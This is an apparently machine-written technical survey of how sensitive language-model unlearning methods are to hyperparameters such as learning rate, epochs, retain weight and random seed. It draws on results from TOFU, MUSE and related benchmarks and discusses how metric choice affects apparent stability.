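# Hyperparameter sensitivity of language model unlearning methods

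## What an unlearning run is and which settings must be chosen

Machine unlearning means removing chosen information from a trained model. For a language model, the information may be a private person's details, the text of a copyrighted book, or knowledge that would help someone build a weapon. The sure way to remove it is to delete the documents that contain it from the training data and retrain from scratch, but this costs far too much to do for every request. Unlearning methods are meant to approximate the same result by training the finished model a little further, with an objective that works against the unwanted material.

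Each of these methods has settings, or hyperparameters, that must be chosen before the run starts, such as how large the updates are, how many passes to make, and how much weight to put on keeping everything else. A configuration is one complete choice of settings. Wang, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Effective Evaluations and Comparisons for LLM Unlearning Methods*, found that careful tuning could improve some of the oldest and simplest methods enough that they might overtake newer ones. They also suspected that part of the newer methods' apparent success came from removing too much or too little.

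### The objective

An unlearning run needs two collections of text. The forget set D_f holds the examples whose content the model should lose. The retain set D_r holds examples that stand in for everything it should keep. Training then minimises a weighted sum over the model's weights θ:

L(θ) = γ · L_forget(θ; D_f) + α · L_retain(θ; D_r)

Here γ is the forget weight and α is the retain weight. (Some papers write λ for α and omit γ.) Methods differ mostly in the forget loss. Gradient ascent flips the sign of the ordinary prediction loss, so that training makes the correct answer less likely. Preference losses, of which negative preference optimisation (NPO) is the best known, treat the correct answer as a response to avoid and push its probability below that given by the original model. Representation losses act on the network's internal activations. Representation misdirection for unlearning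 (RMU), for example, pushes the activations at one layer towards a random vector whenever the model processes forget text. Methods with replacement targets keep the ordinary prediction loss but change the answer, for instance to "I don't know". *LLM Unlearning Under the Microscope* (Fan, Wang and colleagues, 2025) sorts twelve recent methods in nearly the same way, but puts gradient ascent and NPO in one family.

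The retain loss has fewer variants. It is usually either the prediction loss on retain examples or a KL divergence penalty for moving away from the original model's predictions on them. RMU instead penalises changes from the original model's activations.

### What the forget set contains

Four benchmarks recur in this literature. *TOFU* (Maini, Feng and colleagues, 2024) uses 200 fictional authors invented by GPT-4, with 20 questions and answers about each, and the model must lose everything about some of them. *MUSE* (Lee, Huang and colleagues, 2024) uses real text, with BBC news articles in one half and the Harry Potter books in the other, and the model must lose both the wording and the facts. *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) targets hazardous knowledge in biosecurity, cybersecurity and chemistry. Accuracy on its several thousand multiple-choice questions should fall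 while general ability stays up. *RWKU* (2024) targets 200 famous people from Wikipedia, with 13,131 probes for what the model still knows about them and 11,379 for neighbouring knowledge that it should keep.

In TOFU and MUSE, researchers train the target material into the model before removing it, so they can also train a retain-only model, which never saw the forget set, for comparison. WMDP and RWKU target knowledge that off-the-shelf models acquired during ordinary pretraining. A retain-only model for these benchmarks would require repeating pretraining without the relevant documents, and it may not be possible to find them all.

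### The settings

Every run needs a learning rate, a batch size, an optimiser and a number of epochs, where an epoch normally means one pass through the forget set. Published defaults are similar. Maini and colleagues used the AdamW optimiser with a learning rate of 10⁻⁵, a batch size of 32 and five epochs, warming up the learning rate during the first epoch. Lee and colleagues used the same optimiser, learning rate and batch size, but held the rate constant and allowed up to ten epochs.

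Little reported testing supports the default learning rate of 10⁻⁵. TOFU lists three rates that were tried, 10⁻⁵, 10⁻⁶ and 5·10⁻⁷, and reports that 10⁻⁶ barely changed the weights. The default is the largest of the three, so these trials don't show what happens at higher rates.

One must also choose which weights to train. Full training updates all of them. Adapters (usually LoRA, which adds small trainable matrices and leaves the original weights frozen) take less compute but add more settings to choose. *Towards Robust and Parameter-Efficient Knowledge Unlearning for LLMs* (2024) ran the TOFU task with LoRA and found that the adapters' starting values significantly affected how efficiently the model unlearned.

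The remaining settings apply only to particular families of methods. Preference losses have a shape parameter β, which in NPO controls how far the model may move from its starting point. RMU requires a choice of layer and a steering coefficient c, which is the length of the random vector. *OpenUnlearning* (Dorna, Mekala and colleagues, 2025), a shared code base for comparing methods, gives the grids searched on Llama-3.2-1B, a small open model with 16 layers. Some of these grids appear below.

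| Method | Forget loss | Learning rates (× 10⁻⁵) | Other settings | Configurations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GradDiff | gradient ascent | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | α: 1, 2, 5, 10 | 20 |
| IdkNLL | replacement target | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | α: 1, 2, 5, 10 | 20 |
| NPO | preference | 1, 2, 5 | α: 1, 2, 5; β: 0.05, 0.1, 0.5 | 27 |
| RMU | representation | 1, 2, 5 | c: 1, 10, 100; layer: 6, 11, 16 | 27 |

The last column is the product of the numbers of values tried for each setting. Three values for each of three settings require 27 runs, even with epochs, batch size and optimiser fixed. The values of c span a factor of 100, while the learning rates span only a factor of five. The lowest learning rate is the highest on the TOFU team's list.

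These four grids do not include the forget weight γ, but this matters little. AdamW divides each gradient by a running estimate of its size, so multiplying γ and α by the same number leaves the updates almost unchanged, and only their ratio has much effect. The same α can still have quite different effects in two methods, because a squared distance between activations and a log-probability are on different scales. A value of α that suits NPO is therefore little help in choosing one for RMU.

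### One run on TOFU

Suppose the task is forget10, the TOFU split in which the model must lose 10% of the authors.

To create the starting model for the run, Maini and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B, an open model with seven billion parameters, for five epochs on all 4,000 question-answer pairs about the fictitious authors. This raised the overlap between its answers and the correct ones from 0.36 to 0.98, measured by a ROUGE score on which 1 means that every word of the reference answer appears in order. Because the authors are invented, practically everything specific the model can produce about them comes from those pairs.

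The pairs are then split into a forget set, which contains the 400 pairs about 20 authors, and a retain set, which contains the other 3,600. Fine-tuning a second copy of the base model on only the retain set produces the retain-only model.

In the unlearning stage, gradient difference (GradDiff in the table) pairs each forget example with a randomly drawn retain example. The trainer raises the loss on the forget example and lowers it on the retain example. In the original TOFU version, both loss terms have a weight of 1. With 400 forget examples and 32 per batch, there are 13 updates per epoch and about 65 in the whole run, compared with 625 for fine-tuning on the full data. The first 13 updates are warm-up. With so few updates, the run has little chance to recover from a learning rate that is off by a factor of two.

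Scoring produces two numbers, model utility and forget quality. Model utility is the harmonic mean of nine scores, three measures on each of three sets of questions: the retained authors, real authors, and general facts about the world. The benchmark uses a harmonic mean because it drops towards zero if any one of the nine scores does. Forget quality is a p-value from a statistical comparison of the unlearned model with the retain-only model, and it is high when the two are hard to tell apart. On the larger forget sets, the TOFU team found no method that did well on both, and the models with high forget quality had become unusable.

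Later work often adds a third measure, extraction strength, which scores how little of an answer's beginning the model needs in order to complete the rest. Give the model the question and the first k tokens of the correct answer, and find the smallest k from which it continues word for word to the end. For an answer y of |y| tokens,

extraction strength = 1 − k / |y|

One TOFU answer is "Carmen Montenegro predominantly writes in the genre of Historical Fiction", which is ten tokens if each word counts as one. A model that produces the whole sentence unaided scores 1. If it must be given the first eight words before it supplies "Historical Fiction", it scores 0.2, even though it clearly still has the fact. A low score on a single answer therefore does not always mean that the model has lost the information.

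Extraction strength, averaged over a forget set, was more robust than the other measures in two comparisons. Wang and colleagues compared how closely five measures' scores correlated before and after four kinds of attack on the unlearned model. Relearning, which is brief fine-tuning meant to bring the knowledge back, lowered the correlation most. On forget data, the correlation between scores before and after relearning was 0.75 for extraction strength, 0.70 for perplexity and 0.65 for exact memorisation (the share of tokens the model gets right). Dorna and colleagues tested twelve measures in a different way, partly by checking how well each distinguished 30 models trained on the target facts from 30 trained without them, and extraction strength again ranked first overall.

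### Over-unlearning and under-unlearning

An unlearning run can change the model too little or too much. Over-unlearning changes it more than the removal requires. Maini and colleagues give an example from Llama-2-7B after two epochs of gradient ascent with a KL penalty on retain data. Asked about the future career of an invented author, Raven Marais, the model answered, "With a successful Marais Marauders series behind running running running". The model had lost the fact, but it could also no longer finish a sentence.

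Under-unlearning leaves the target knowledge in place. For example, an unlearned model might no longer reproduce the sentence about Carmen Montenegro but still reply, "Her primary literary genre is Historical Fiction" (an illustration, not a recorded output). The retain-only model would also answer fluently but would probably name the wrong genre.

Lee and colleagues draw the same distinction using loss. A model has a certain typical loss on text it never trained on. Under-unlearning leaves the loss on forget text below that level, and over-unlearning pushes it far above. Both are bad for privacy, since an outsider can also infer from an unusually high loss that the text was once in the training data. Their leakage score is zero when the unlearned model matches a retrained one, strongly negative for under-unlearning and strongly positive for over-unlearning.

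On the news articles, gradient ascent scored +108 with a prediction loss on retain data and −96 with a KL penalty instead, using the same learning rate, batch size and stopping rule. The same change took NPO from +106 to −96. Changing the form of the retain loss therefore moved both methods from over-unlearning to under-unlearning. On the Harry Potter books, however, all four combinations scored on the under-unlearning side.

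### Why tuning is harder than in ordinary training

Unlearning has no single number for choosing the best configuration. In ordinary training, the trainer can usually try several configurations and keep the one with the lowest loss on held-out data.

The forget loss cannot be used to choose the settings, because its best value is neither the highest nor the lowest. In MUSE, the model retrained without the news articles still scored 33 out of 100 on questions about them, compared with 64 for the original model. Plain gradient ascent went past that target, scoring zero on the questions and zero on utility. Finding the target score requires retraining the model, which unlearning is meant to avoid.

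Retaining more ability is better, but this goal conflicts with removal. Wang and colleagues give the typical case of two unlearned models, where gradient ascent removes more and NPO retains more. Choosing between them requires deciding how much retained ability a given amount of removal is worth.

One option is to combine removal and utility into a single score, so that the formula sets the trade-off between them. Dorna and colleagues tuned every method on the harmonic mean of a removal score and a utility score. They deliberately left out privacy measures, which need a retain-only model or matched held-out data that a real developer would lack. This rule is reasonable, but it rewards over-unlearning more than matching the retain-only model, which is what unlearning tries to imitate. The tuned GradDiff model scored 0.97 for removal and 0.79 for utility, a mean of 0.87. The retain-only model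 scored 0.31 and 0.99, a mean of about 0.47. (The paper prints 0.58, apparently carried over from a version of the score that includes privacy.) The search over 20 GradDiff configurations seems to have selected an over-unlearned model, since the winner scored 0.003 out of 1 on privacy.

Stopping rules have the same problem. Lee and colleagues ended each run at the first epoch where utility fell below that of the retrained model, so their rule also requires the retrained model. On the news articles, the original model scored 55.2 and the threshold was 55.0, so a loss of about 0.2 points could end a run. Plain gradient ascent still finished with a utility of 0.0, so the whole collapse happened within a single epoch.

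## How sensitivity to settings is measured

A method is sensitive to a setting if a small change in that setting greatly changes the result. There are several ways to measure this, and they can give conflicting results for the same runs.

### Four measures

The simplest measure is the spread of scores over a sweep, which is a set of runs that differ only in one or more settings. The spread can be the gap between the worst and best scores or the standard deviation. Both depend heavily on which values the sweep includes. For example, any method looks sensitive if the sweep includes a learning rate high enough to destroy the model.

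The width of the working range avoids some of this problem. The working range is the set of hyperparameter values for which the method passes two thresholds, one for forgetting and one for utility, both fixed before anyone looks at the results. Ratios usually matter more than differences, so a method that works for learning rates from 10⁻⁵ to 4·10⁻⁵ has a working range of a factor of four. If the sweep stops before the method fails, the measured width is only a lower bound.

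The share of configurations that pass both thresholds can measure sensitivity to several settings at once. If 9 of 27 configurations pass, someone who picks one at random has a one in three chance of success. Like the spread, this share depends on the grid. *Forget What Comes Next* (Shkabrii, Plant and Pawelczyk, 2026) widened each method's ranges until the runs went from barely changing the model to reaching the forgetting target, and added values where the results changed sharply. This is good for tracing a trade-off, but it deliberately includes many failing runs, so the share that pass would reveal little about the method.

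The fourth measure is the expected best score after n trials, which Dodge, Gururangan and colleagues (2019), in *Show Your Work*, proposed for language processing in general. Suppose N configurations have scores v₁ ≤ v₂ ≤ … ≤ v_N. Then

expected best after n trials = Σᵢ vᵢ · [(i/N)ⁿ − ((i−1)/N)ⁿ]

The term (i/N)ⁿ is the probability that n random draws all land among the i lowest scores. Subtracting ((i−1)/N)ⁿ gives the probability that vᵢ is the best score drawn. The calculation reuses the runs from the search, so it needs no extra training.

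Suppose two hypothetical methods have five configurations each. Method A scores 0.9 in one configuration and 0.1 in the other four, and method B scores 0.6 in all five. The chance that n random draws all miss A's good configuration is 0.8ⁿ, so A's expected best score is 0.9 − 0.8 × 0.8ⁿ.

| Trials | A, draws may repeat | A, no repeats | B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.26 | 0.26 | 0.60 |
| 2 | 0.39 | 0.42 | 0.60 |
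| 3 | 0.49 | 0.58 | 0.60 |
| 4 | 0.57 | 0.74 | 0.60 |
| 5 | 0.64 | 0.90 | 0.60 |

If configurations are drawn at random, B leads with up to four trials and A leads with five or more. The other three measures favour B at any budget. For example, with a pass mark of 0.5, all of B's configurations pass but only one in five of A's do. A paper that reports only the best score favours A, and its readers cannot tell that A needs more tuning.

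The third column of the table assumes that no configuration is tried twice, and there A leads from four trials onward. Tang, Lee and colleagues (2020), in *Showing Your Work Doesn't Always Work*, criticised the original formula on related grounds. Its estimates tend to be too low, and drawing without repeats removes this bias. However, Dodge, Gururangan and colleagues (2021), in *Expected Validation Performance and Estimation of a Random Variable's Maximum*, found that the unbiased version varies more from one search to the next. They ran 100 trials for each of two text classifiers, drew smaller searches of 15 to 30 trials from them, and counted how often each formula led to the wrong choice of classifier. The unbiased formula did so more often, so they recommend the original.

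The ranking of methods can change with the tuning budget. On a five-way sentiment task, Dodge and colleagues found that logistic regression, a simple linear model, had higher expected accuracy than a neural network for budgets of up to about 10 trials, but lower expected accuracy for larger budgets. One alternative is to give every method the same budget. *Benchmarking Neural Network Training Algorithms* (2023) gives each algorithm 20 tuning trials, repeats the whole search five times and scores the median.

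The expected best score has an additional weakness for unlearning because it assumes that the developer can recognise the best run. That is often impossible without a retain-only model, in which case the developer will do worse than the formula predicts.

### One setting at a time or several together

The kind of sweep that needs the least compute starts from a tuned configuration and varies one setting at a time. With three settings and three values each, this takes 7 runs, compared with 27 for the full grid.

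Sweeping one setting at a time takes fewer runs than a joint grid, but it can miss interactions between settings. Suppose a method has two settings, each of which can be 1, 2 or 4, and it works only when their product is 4. Three of the nine combinations work: 1 and 4, 2 and 2, and 4 and 1. A one-at-a-time sweep around the middle point, 2 and 2, finds only that point, so each setting appears to have a single workable value. All three values of each setting can work if the other setting changes to match, but only a joint grid or random draws over both settings can reveal this.

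One-at-a-time sweeps can also make a method look easier to tune than it is. They hold every other setting at an already tuned value, but a new user has to find good values for all the settings.

Joint searches require a lot of computation. Shkabrii and colleagues tried about 2,400 settings over seven methods and eight benchmarks, or roughly 43 for each combination of method and benchmark, which took about 2,000 hours on H100 processors. On one of the benchmarks they gave every method nine runs, normally three learning rates crossed with three values of one other setting. Gradient ascent has no other setting to tune, so they tried nine learning rates.

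The PINT paper summarises each search by its frontier, which is the best utility the method reached at each level of forgetting. The area under the frontier is 1 if the method reaches the target with no loss of utility. PINT, the paper's own method, averaged 0.95, and no other method averaged above 0.90. This area is a fair way to compare what the methods can do after a large search, but it doesn't measure sensitivity, because a method with one good run and 42 bad ones can have the same frontier as a method with 43 good ones.

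### How the metric changes the result

The choice of score can make the same runs look stable or unstable. TOFU's forget quality is an extreme case.

For each forget question, TOFU computes a truth ratio: the average probability that the model gives to several wrong answers, divided by the probability that it gives to a paraphrase of the right one, with an adjustment for length. A Kolmogorov–Smirnov test then compares the truth ratios of the unlearned model with those of the retain-only model. The test finds the largest vertical gap between the two cumulative distributions, a distance D between 0 and 1, and converts it to a p-value. *Temper-Then-Tilt* (2026) gives the approximation

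forget quality ≈ 2 · exp(−|D_f| · D²)

where |D_f| is the number of forget questions. With 200 questions on each side, as in TOFU's forget05 split, a distance of 0.10 gives about 0.27, a distance of 0.15 gives 0.02, and a distance of 0.20 gives 0.0007. Doubling the distance divides the score by about 400.

The size of the forget set matters just as much. A distance of 0.20 gives about 0.40 on forget01, which has 40 questions, and about 0.0000002 on forget10, which has 400. A method with that distance on all three splits would seem to work on the smallest and fail on the largest.

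Some papers, including *Reference-Specific Unlearning Metrics Can Hide the Truth* (2025), report the base-10 logarithm of the p-value under the same name. The three values for forget05 then become −0.6, −1.7 and −3.2. The spread of a sweep comes mostly from differences among good runs on the plain scale, where all the bad runs are close to zero, but mostly from differences among bad runs on the log scale. *Reference-Specific Unlearning Metrics Can Hide the Truth* also found that the score depends heavily on whether the calculation uses the original correct answer or a paraphrase.

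Forget quality should also be reported with a utility score, because Maini and colleagues wanted the test to return a high p-value even for a model with random weights, which has learned nothing about the forget set.

The problem is milder on other benchmarks. Shkabrii and colleagues measured forgetting of MUSE's news articles in two ways on the same runs. When they asked questions about the articles, every method lost at least a third of its utility before it forgot as much as the retrained model. When they tested whether the model could reproduce the articles word for word, PINT reached the retrained model's level with 91% of its utility left. With a utility threshold of 80%, no configuration would pass the question test, but at least one would pass the word-for-word test.

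### The Nullify sweeps

Sweeps in *Nullify* (Zhai, Liu and colleagues, 2026) show how much depends on these choices. Nullify adds a correction to the activations at ten layers while the model reads a prompt, without changing the model's weights. The correction pushes answers to forget questions towards "I don't know" and should leave answers to other questions almost unchanged. Two numbers control its size. The first, λ, is a ridge coefficient that damps the correction when the method solves for it, and is unrelated to the retain weight. The second, the steering strength, multiplies the correction afterwards.

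The sweep below uses Llama-2-7B on forget05. For each λ, Zhai and colleagues chose the steering strength that gave the highest forget quality. The distances are not in their paper and come from inverting the p-value formula, including its later terms because without them the formula gives p-values above 1 at small distances.

| λ | Best steering strength (absolute value) | Forget quality | Implied distance | Model utility |
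|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.5 | 0.000 | over 0.20 | 0.556 |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 0.000 | over 0.20 | 0.585 |
| 1 | 1.5 | 0.068 | 0.130 | 0.606 |
| 3 | 1.5 | 0.866 | 0.060 | 0.621 |
| 5 | 1.5 | 0.628 | 0.075 | 0.623 |
| 10 | 2.0 | 0.965 | 0.050 | 0.622 |
| 30 | 2.5 | 0.545 | 0.080 | 0.623 |
| 50 | 2.0 | 0.466 | 0.085 | 0.627 |
| 100 | 3.0 | 0.628 | 0.075 | 0.625 |
| 300 | 3.0 | 0.142 | 0.115 | 0.628 |

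Forget quality covers nearly its whole possible range, from 0.000 to 0.965, while utility ranges only from 0.556 to 0.628. The sweep is good evidence that λ has little effect on utility when λ is above about 1, but much weaker evidence that forgetting is unstable. Between λ = 3 and λ = 100, forget quality fluctuates between 0.466 and 0.965, but the distance varies only between 0.050 and 0.085. With 200 questions, the distance changes in steps of 0.005, so the best and worst of these six runs are seven steps apart. Below λ = 1, forgetting fails by both measures.

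The working range depends on the threshold for forget quality. Suppose utility must be at least 0.60. If forget quality must exceed 0.05, a common cut-off for calling two distributions different, eight of the ten values of λ pass, and the working range is at least a factor of 300. If the threshold is 0.5, five values pass, but λ = 50 fails even though values on either side of it pass. If it is 0.9, only λ = 10 passes. The 0.05 threshold is the easiest to defend because forget quality is a p-value. A p-value of 0.5 is no evidence of a difference, and the test provides little basis for preferring 0.965 to 0.545.

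A bigger limitation is that the sweep retunes the steering strength for each value of λ and reports only the best of several runs, so it does not show the effect of changing λ alone. The best strength also rises from 1.5 to 3.0 as λ grows, an interaction that varying one setting at a time would miss. This fits the formula, in which a larger λ shrinks the correction and a larger strength compensates.

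Zhai and colleagues also varied the steering strength with λ fixed at 10. They report that forget quality stays above 0.92 for strengths from 1.9 to 2.3, which they describe as a wide plateau. The highest strength in that range is about 1.2 times the lowest. Forget quality falls to 0.545 at a strength of 1.6 and to 0.713 at 2.5, though the implied distance is still no more than 0.08.

In a third sweep, they changed the share of activation directions that the correction can use, and again chose the strength anew. Shares of 0.40, 0.60 and 0.75 gave forget qualities of 0.793, 0.394 and 0.965. A real effect of this setting would probably be smoother, but they report no repeat runs, so it is unclear how much of the fall and rise is noise. Nullify involves no random training, so any noise would have to come from the two trained models on which the score depends, the one that Nullify steers and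 the retain-only model.

### Variation between random seeds

Most unlearning runs depend partly on a random seed, which sets the order of the examples, among other things. Two runs with identical settings but different seeds give different scores. A difference between configurations means little unless it is clearly larger than the variation between seeds.

Several papers report small variation across random seeds. In *BLADE*, Toufikuzzaman, Mousavi and Lee (2026) ran eight methods with five seeds each on three TOFU splits and scored them on a harmonic mean of utility and two measures of forgetting. The standard deviation was 0.02 or less in 21 of the 24 combinations of method and split. *Enhanced Masked Diffusion Unlearning* (2026) studies language models that fill in masked words instead of writing from left to right. Over three seeds, it reports a word-overlap score on retained TOFU questions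 of 0.794 ± 0.008 for one model and 0.857 ± 0.018 for another.

The exceptions matter more when choosing a method. In Toufikuzzaman and colleagues' runs, BLURNPO, a variant of NPO that treats forgetting and retaining as two nested problems, scored 0.417 ± 0.01 on forget01, 0.541 ± 0.04 on forget05 and 0.154 ± 0.20 on forget10. The standard deviation on forget10 is larger than the mean, which suggests that most of the five runs collapsed and one or two did not. Noise measured on an easy split therefore doesn't reliably predict noise on a hard split.

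Variation between random seeds depends on the metric. *Contrastive Representation Shaping for LLM Unlearning* (2026) added a loss term to SimNPO, a simplified form of NPO, and compared the two versions over three seeds. The main unlearning score rose by 0.100, with a standard deviation of 0.003. The change in how quickly the model relearned the facts was about as large, at −0.101, but its standard deviation was 0.032, about ten times that of the main score.

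Repeat runs of this kind normally start from one fixed model. Training that model is also a random process, and *On the importance of multiple training seeds for evaluating machine unlearning* (2025) varied the training seed instead. It trained five versions of a small Llama model on TOFU, each with a different seed, and ran unlearning once per version on forget01. For gradient ascent and some other methods, the individual runs covered nearly the full range of possible outcomes in both utility and forget quality. Part of the spread in forget quality may come from the metric, since with 40 questions the distance moves in steps of 0.025, but that can't explain the spread in utility. Results for image models can vary as much. *SUPREME* (2026) found standard deviations of 34 and 38 percentage points over ten seeds in its two worst cases, where the choice of forget set was also random.

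As a rough rule, a difference between two single runs is worth interpreting only if it is at least 2.8s, where s is the standard deviation of single runs. This is twice the standard deviation of the difference, which is about 1.4s. For s = 0.02, the threshold is nearly 0.06, and averaging five seeds per method lowers it to about 0.025. On forget10, Toufikuzzaman and colleagues' five-seed averages were 0.617 for gradient difference, with a standard deviation close to zero, and 0.590 for NPO, with a standard deviation of 0.02. The gap of 0.027 is therefore probably real, but it would have been too small to interpret between two single runs.

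Large searches rarely include repeat runs with different seeds. Shkabrii and colleagues used one shared seed for all the methods on each benchmark, and describe PINT as the best method or within 1% of the best on six of the eight benchmarks. A single-seed search cannot show whether a 1% gap reflects a difference between methods or random variation between seeds.

Tuning also makes noise look like progress. *A Boo(n) for Evaluating Architecture Performance* (2018) points out that the best result tends to rise with the number of experiments, a number papers usually don't report. The rise comes partly from finding better settings and partly from luck. If 27 configurations were equally good and differed only by noise with a standard deviation of 0.02, the best of them would score about 0.04 above the average. Rerunning the chosen configuration with new seeds removes this upward bias and takes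 far less compute than repeating the search.

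## Learning rate and number of epochs

Nearly all unlearning methods train the model's weights, so they need a learning rate and a number of steps. Together these settings limit how far the weights can move from their original values. Moving them too little causes under-unlearning, and moving them too far causes over-unlearning.

### How far a run moves the weights

At step t, the optimiser changes each weight by η_t · u_t. Here η_t is the learning rate at that step, and u_t is a direction and size that the optimiser computes from the gradients. In plain gradient descent, u_t is the gradient itself. Adam and AdamW use a running average of recent gradients, divided by the size estimate described earlier, so u_t usually lies between −1 and 1. If the gradient pushes a weight in the same direction at every step, the weight moves over T steps by about

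summed rate = η₁ + η₂ + … + η_T

With a constant rate, this is simply ηT.

The forget10 run described earlier has 65 updates, and its learning rate warms up to 10⁻⁵ over the first 13. The sum of the learning rates over all updates is about 5.9·10⁻⁴ if the rate then stays constant, but only about 3.3·10⁻⁴ if it decays linearly to zero. The decay therefore reduces the sum by almost as much as halving the rate would. Weights in a model of this size are typically around 0.01, so the run can change a weight by a few per cent under either schedule.

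The summed learning rate is closer to an upper bound on how far the weights move than to an estimate of it. When gradients keep changing direction, the updates partly cancel, and the distance grows more like η√T, which is about 8·10⁻⁵ for 65 steps.

In plain gradient descent with small steps and little noise, 60 steps at a learning rate of 10⁻⁵ and 30 steps at 2·10⁻⁵ follow nearly the same path. Under Adam, the two runs can end at different weights, partly because of noise. The random part of the movement scales with the learning rate times the square root of the number of steps (η√T), so it is about 40% larger for the run with fewer, bigger steps. Noisy batches have this effect on any optimiser, but Adam makes it stronger because it rescales updates so that weights with tiny, erratic gradients move about as far per step as the others.

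Another cause is that Adam's averages cover a fixed number of steps. With the usual settings, it averages gradients over roughly the last 10 steps and squared gradients over roughly the last 1,000. Ten steps are a third of the shorter run and a sixth of the longer one. The second average is so long that, in a typical unlearning run, it covers everything since the start. This matters because gradients on the forget set start small, while the model still predicts the answers almost perfectly, and grow as its predictions get worse. The size estimate lags behind. If all gradients grew tenfold after step 52 of 65, for example, the updates would rise to about 1.7 times their normal size, just as the model was starting to deteriorate. (Gradient ascent has no point at which it stops by itself.)

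Adam's first update also moves every weight with a nonzero gradient by the full learning rate, however small that gradient is, because Adam corrects its averages for having no history. Doubling the learning rate doubles the size of this first step, and a warm-up limits the damage it does.

### Batch size and adapters

Batch size changes the number of updates in an epoch. With 400 forget examples and five epochs, a batch size of 32 gives 65 updates, 16 gives 125, and 8 gives 250. At the same learning rate, the summed rate is therefore nearly four times as large with a batch size of 8 as with 32, and Adam's steps don't shrink in proportion to the batch size to offset this. A description such as "five epochs at 10⁻⁵" is incomplete without the batch size and the size of the forget set.

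Adapters usually need a higher learning rate than full training. LoRA's change to each weight matrix is the product of two small matrices. One starts with small random values and the other with zeros, so the adapter changes nothing at first. For example, in an adapter of rank 8 with a scaling factor of 2, on a layer with 4,096 inputs, the random values are about 0.009 in size under a common initialisation. If the learning rate is η, the first update moves each entry of the zero matrix by η, but this changes each of the layer's weights by only about 0.05η, compared with η in full training. The comparison is rough, because an adapter concentrates its change in a few directions, which can affect the output more than scattered changes of the same size.

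Wei, Niu and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Really Forget?*, used a learning rate of 10⁻⁶ for full training and 10⁻⁵ for LoRA. Even at ten times the rate, LoRA often had a milder effect. When they applied gradient ascent to facts phrased as questions, full training of Llama-3-8B left only 26% of the model's answers about neighbouring facts unchanged, while LoRA left 99.6% unchanged. But LoRA also removed much less of the targeted facts, scoring 0.15 for forgetting compared with 0.80 for full training, where 1 is complete removal. Each form of training ran at only one rate, so these results can't show which is better at its own best rate.

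### Training loss and test performance

A developer cannot choose a configuration by its forget loss, but might still hope to use the training loss to decide when to stop. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *UnlearningSoup*, examined how well that loss tracks test performance. They ran unlearning on TOFU's forget10 split with Llama-3.2-1B, varied the random seed and the learning rate, and compared the training loss with a test score for each model. The score combines forgetting and retention:

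deviation = 100 · √(F² + (1 − R)²)

F is extraction strength on the forget set and R is extraction strength on the retain set, so lower deviation is better. A second version uses ROUGE in place of extraction strength. The training loss moved steadily in one direction, while both test scores first improved and then got worse. A developer who kept training as long as the loss improved would train past the best model.

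The formula makes some turning point almost inevitable. The deviation is 100 for a model that recites both sets perfectly (F = 1, R = 1) and also for a ruined model that can recite neither (F = 0, R = 0). Any run that goes from the first state to the second and loses the forget set faster than the retain set must pass through lower values on the way, such as about 22 when F = 0.1 and R = 0.8. The useful finding is that the training loss does not show where the deviation starts to rise again.

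Yang and colleagues also found that the best scores often came from weighted averages of trained models' weights. This would be expected if some runs stopped short of the best region and others went past it. However, the deviation rewards over-unlearning, like the score that Dorna and colleagues used for tuning, because it is best when F is zero.

The retain loss can stay almost flat while the forget loss goes far beyond any sensible target, so monitoring the retain loss alone does not reliably show when unlearning has gone too far.

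### A wide range and a narrow one

The clearest example comes from Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*. They trained a 100-million-parameter language model, modelled on Google's Gemma 2, on a billion tokens each of English and Korean. They then tried to remove the Korean and keep the English, running each method at eight learning rates. The table gives the loss on held-out text at five of these rates for gradient difference (GradDiff) and RMU.

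| Learning rate (× 10⁻⁵) | GradDiff, Korean | GradDiff, English | RMU, Korean | RMU, English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| before unlearning | 3.47 | 4.94 | 3.47 | 4.94 |
| 1 | 30.56 | 5.03 | 7.27 | 5.46 |
| 2 | 31.58 | 4.99 | 8.85 | 6.10 |
| 4 | 32.91 | 5.01 | 10.22 | 7.66 |
| 7 | 34.69 | 5.06 | 10.96 | 9.49 |
| 8 | 35.13 | 5.08 | 11.28 | 9.85 |

For gradient difference, the learning rate hardly seems to matter. At rates from 10⁻⁵ to 7·10⁻⁵, the final Korean loss was between 30.6 and 34.7, and the English loss stayed near 5.0. Even at the highest rate, English perplexity was only about 15% above its starting value. All eight rates work if the only requirements are that Korean text becomes very unlikely and the model retains its English, so the working range spans at least a factor of eight.

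However, a model that guessed uniformly among Gemma's roughly 256,000 tokens would have a loss of about 12.5, so even the lowest rate made the correct Korean tokens far less likely than chance. The working range extends below the lowest rate tested. If the unlearned model had to match one trained only on English, the range of workable rates might be narrower or lie entirely outside the sweep.

One likely reason for the wide range is that English and Korean text have few tokens in common. Gradient difference can make Korean tokens unlikely everywhere without harming predictions on English text, which almost never contains them. A second experiment in the same paper supports this explanation. The model had to lose multiplication and division but keep addition and subtraction. The two kinds of problem share digits, sentence patterns and probably much of the computation the model uses to read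 the question. This table shows the accuracy of gradient difference at all eight rates.

| Learning rate (× 10⁻⁶) | Multiplication and division | Addition and subtraction |
|---|---|---|
| before unlearning | 0.868 | 0.875 |
| 6 | 0.838 | 0.913 |
| 7 | 0.833 | 0.908 |
| 8 | 0.015 | 0.815 |
| 9 | 0.000 | 0.740 |
| 10 | 0.000 | 0.748 |
| 20 | 0.000 | 0.183 |
| 30 | 0.280 | 0.803 |
| 40 | 0.178 | 0.790 |

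A 14% increase in the learning rate, from 7·10⁻⁶ to 8·10⁻⁶, took the model from almost no forgetting to almost complete forgetting. If accuracy must be at most 0.05 on the forget set and at least 0.70 on the retain set, three of the tested rates pass, and the highest is only 1.25 times the lowest. The passing range around these points could be wider, because its limits fall between tested rates, but its highest rate can't be more than about 2.9 times its lowest. Results are also erratic at higher rates. Accuracy on the retain set collapsed at 2·10⁻⁵ but was back at 0.80 at 3·10⁻⁵, where the model could also still do some multiplication. A sweep of only 10⁻⁵, 2·10⁻⁵ and 3·10⁻⁵ would therefore be very confusing.

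MaxEnt, a method that trains the model to guess uniformly on the forget set, shows the same contrast between tasks. On the language task, it kept English loss below 5.0 at all eight rates. On arithmetic, it passed the same two thresholds only from 8·10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴, a range that again spans a factor of 1.25. Those rates are ten times higher than those that worked for gradient difference, so giving both methods the same learning rate would have made one of them look ineffective.

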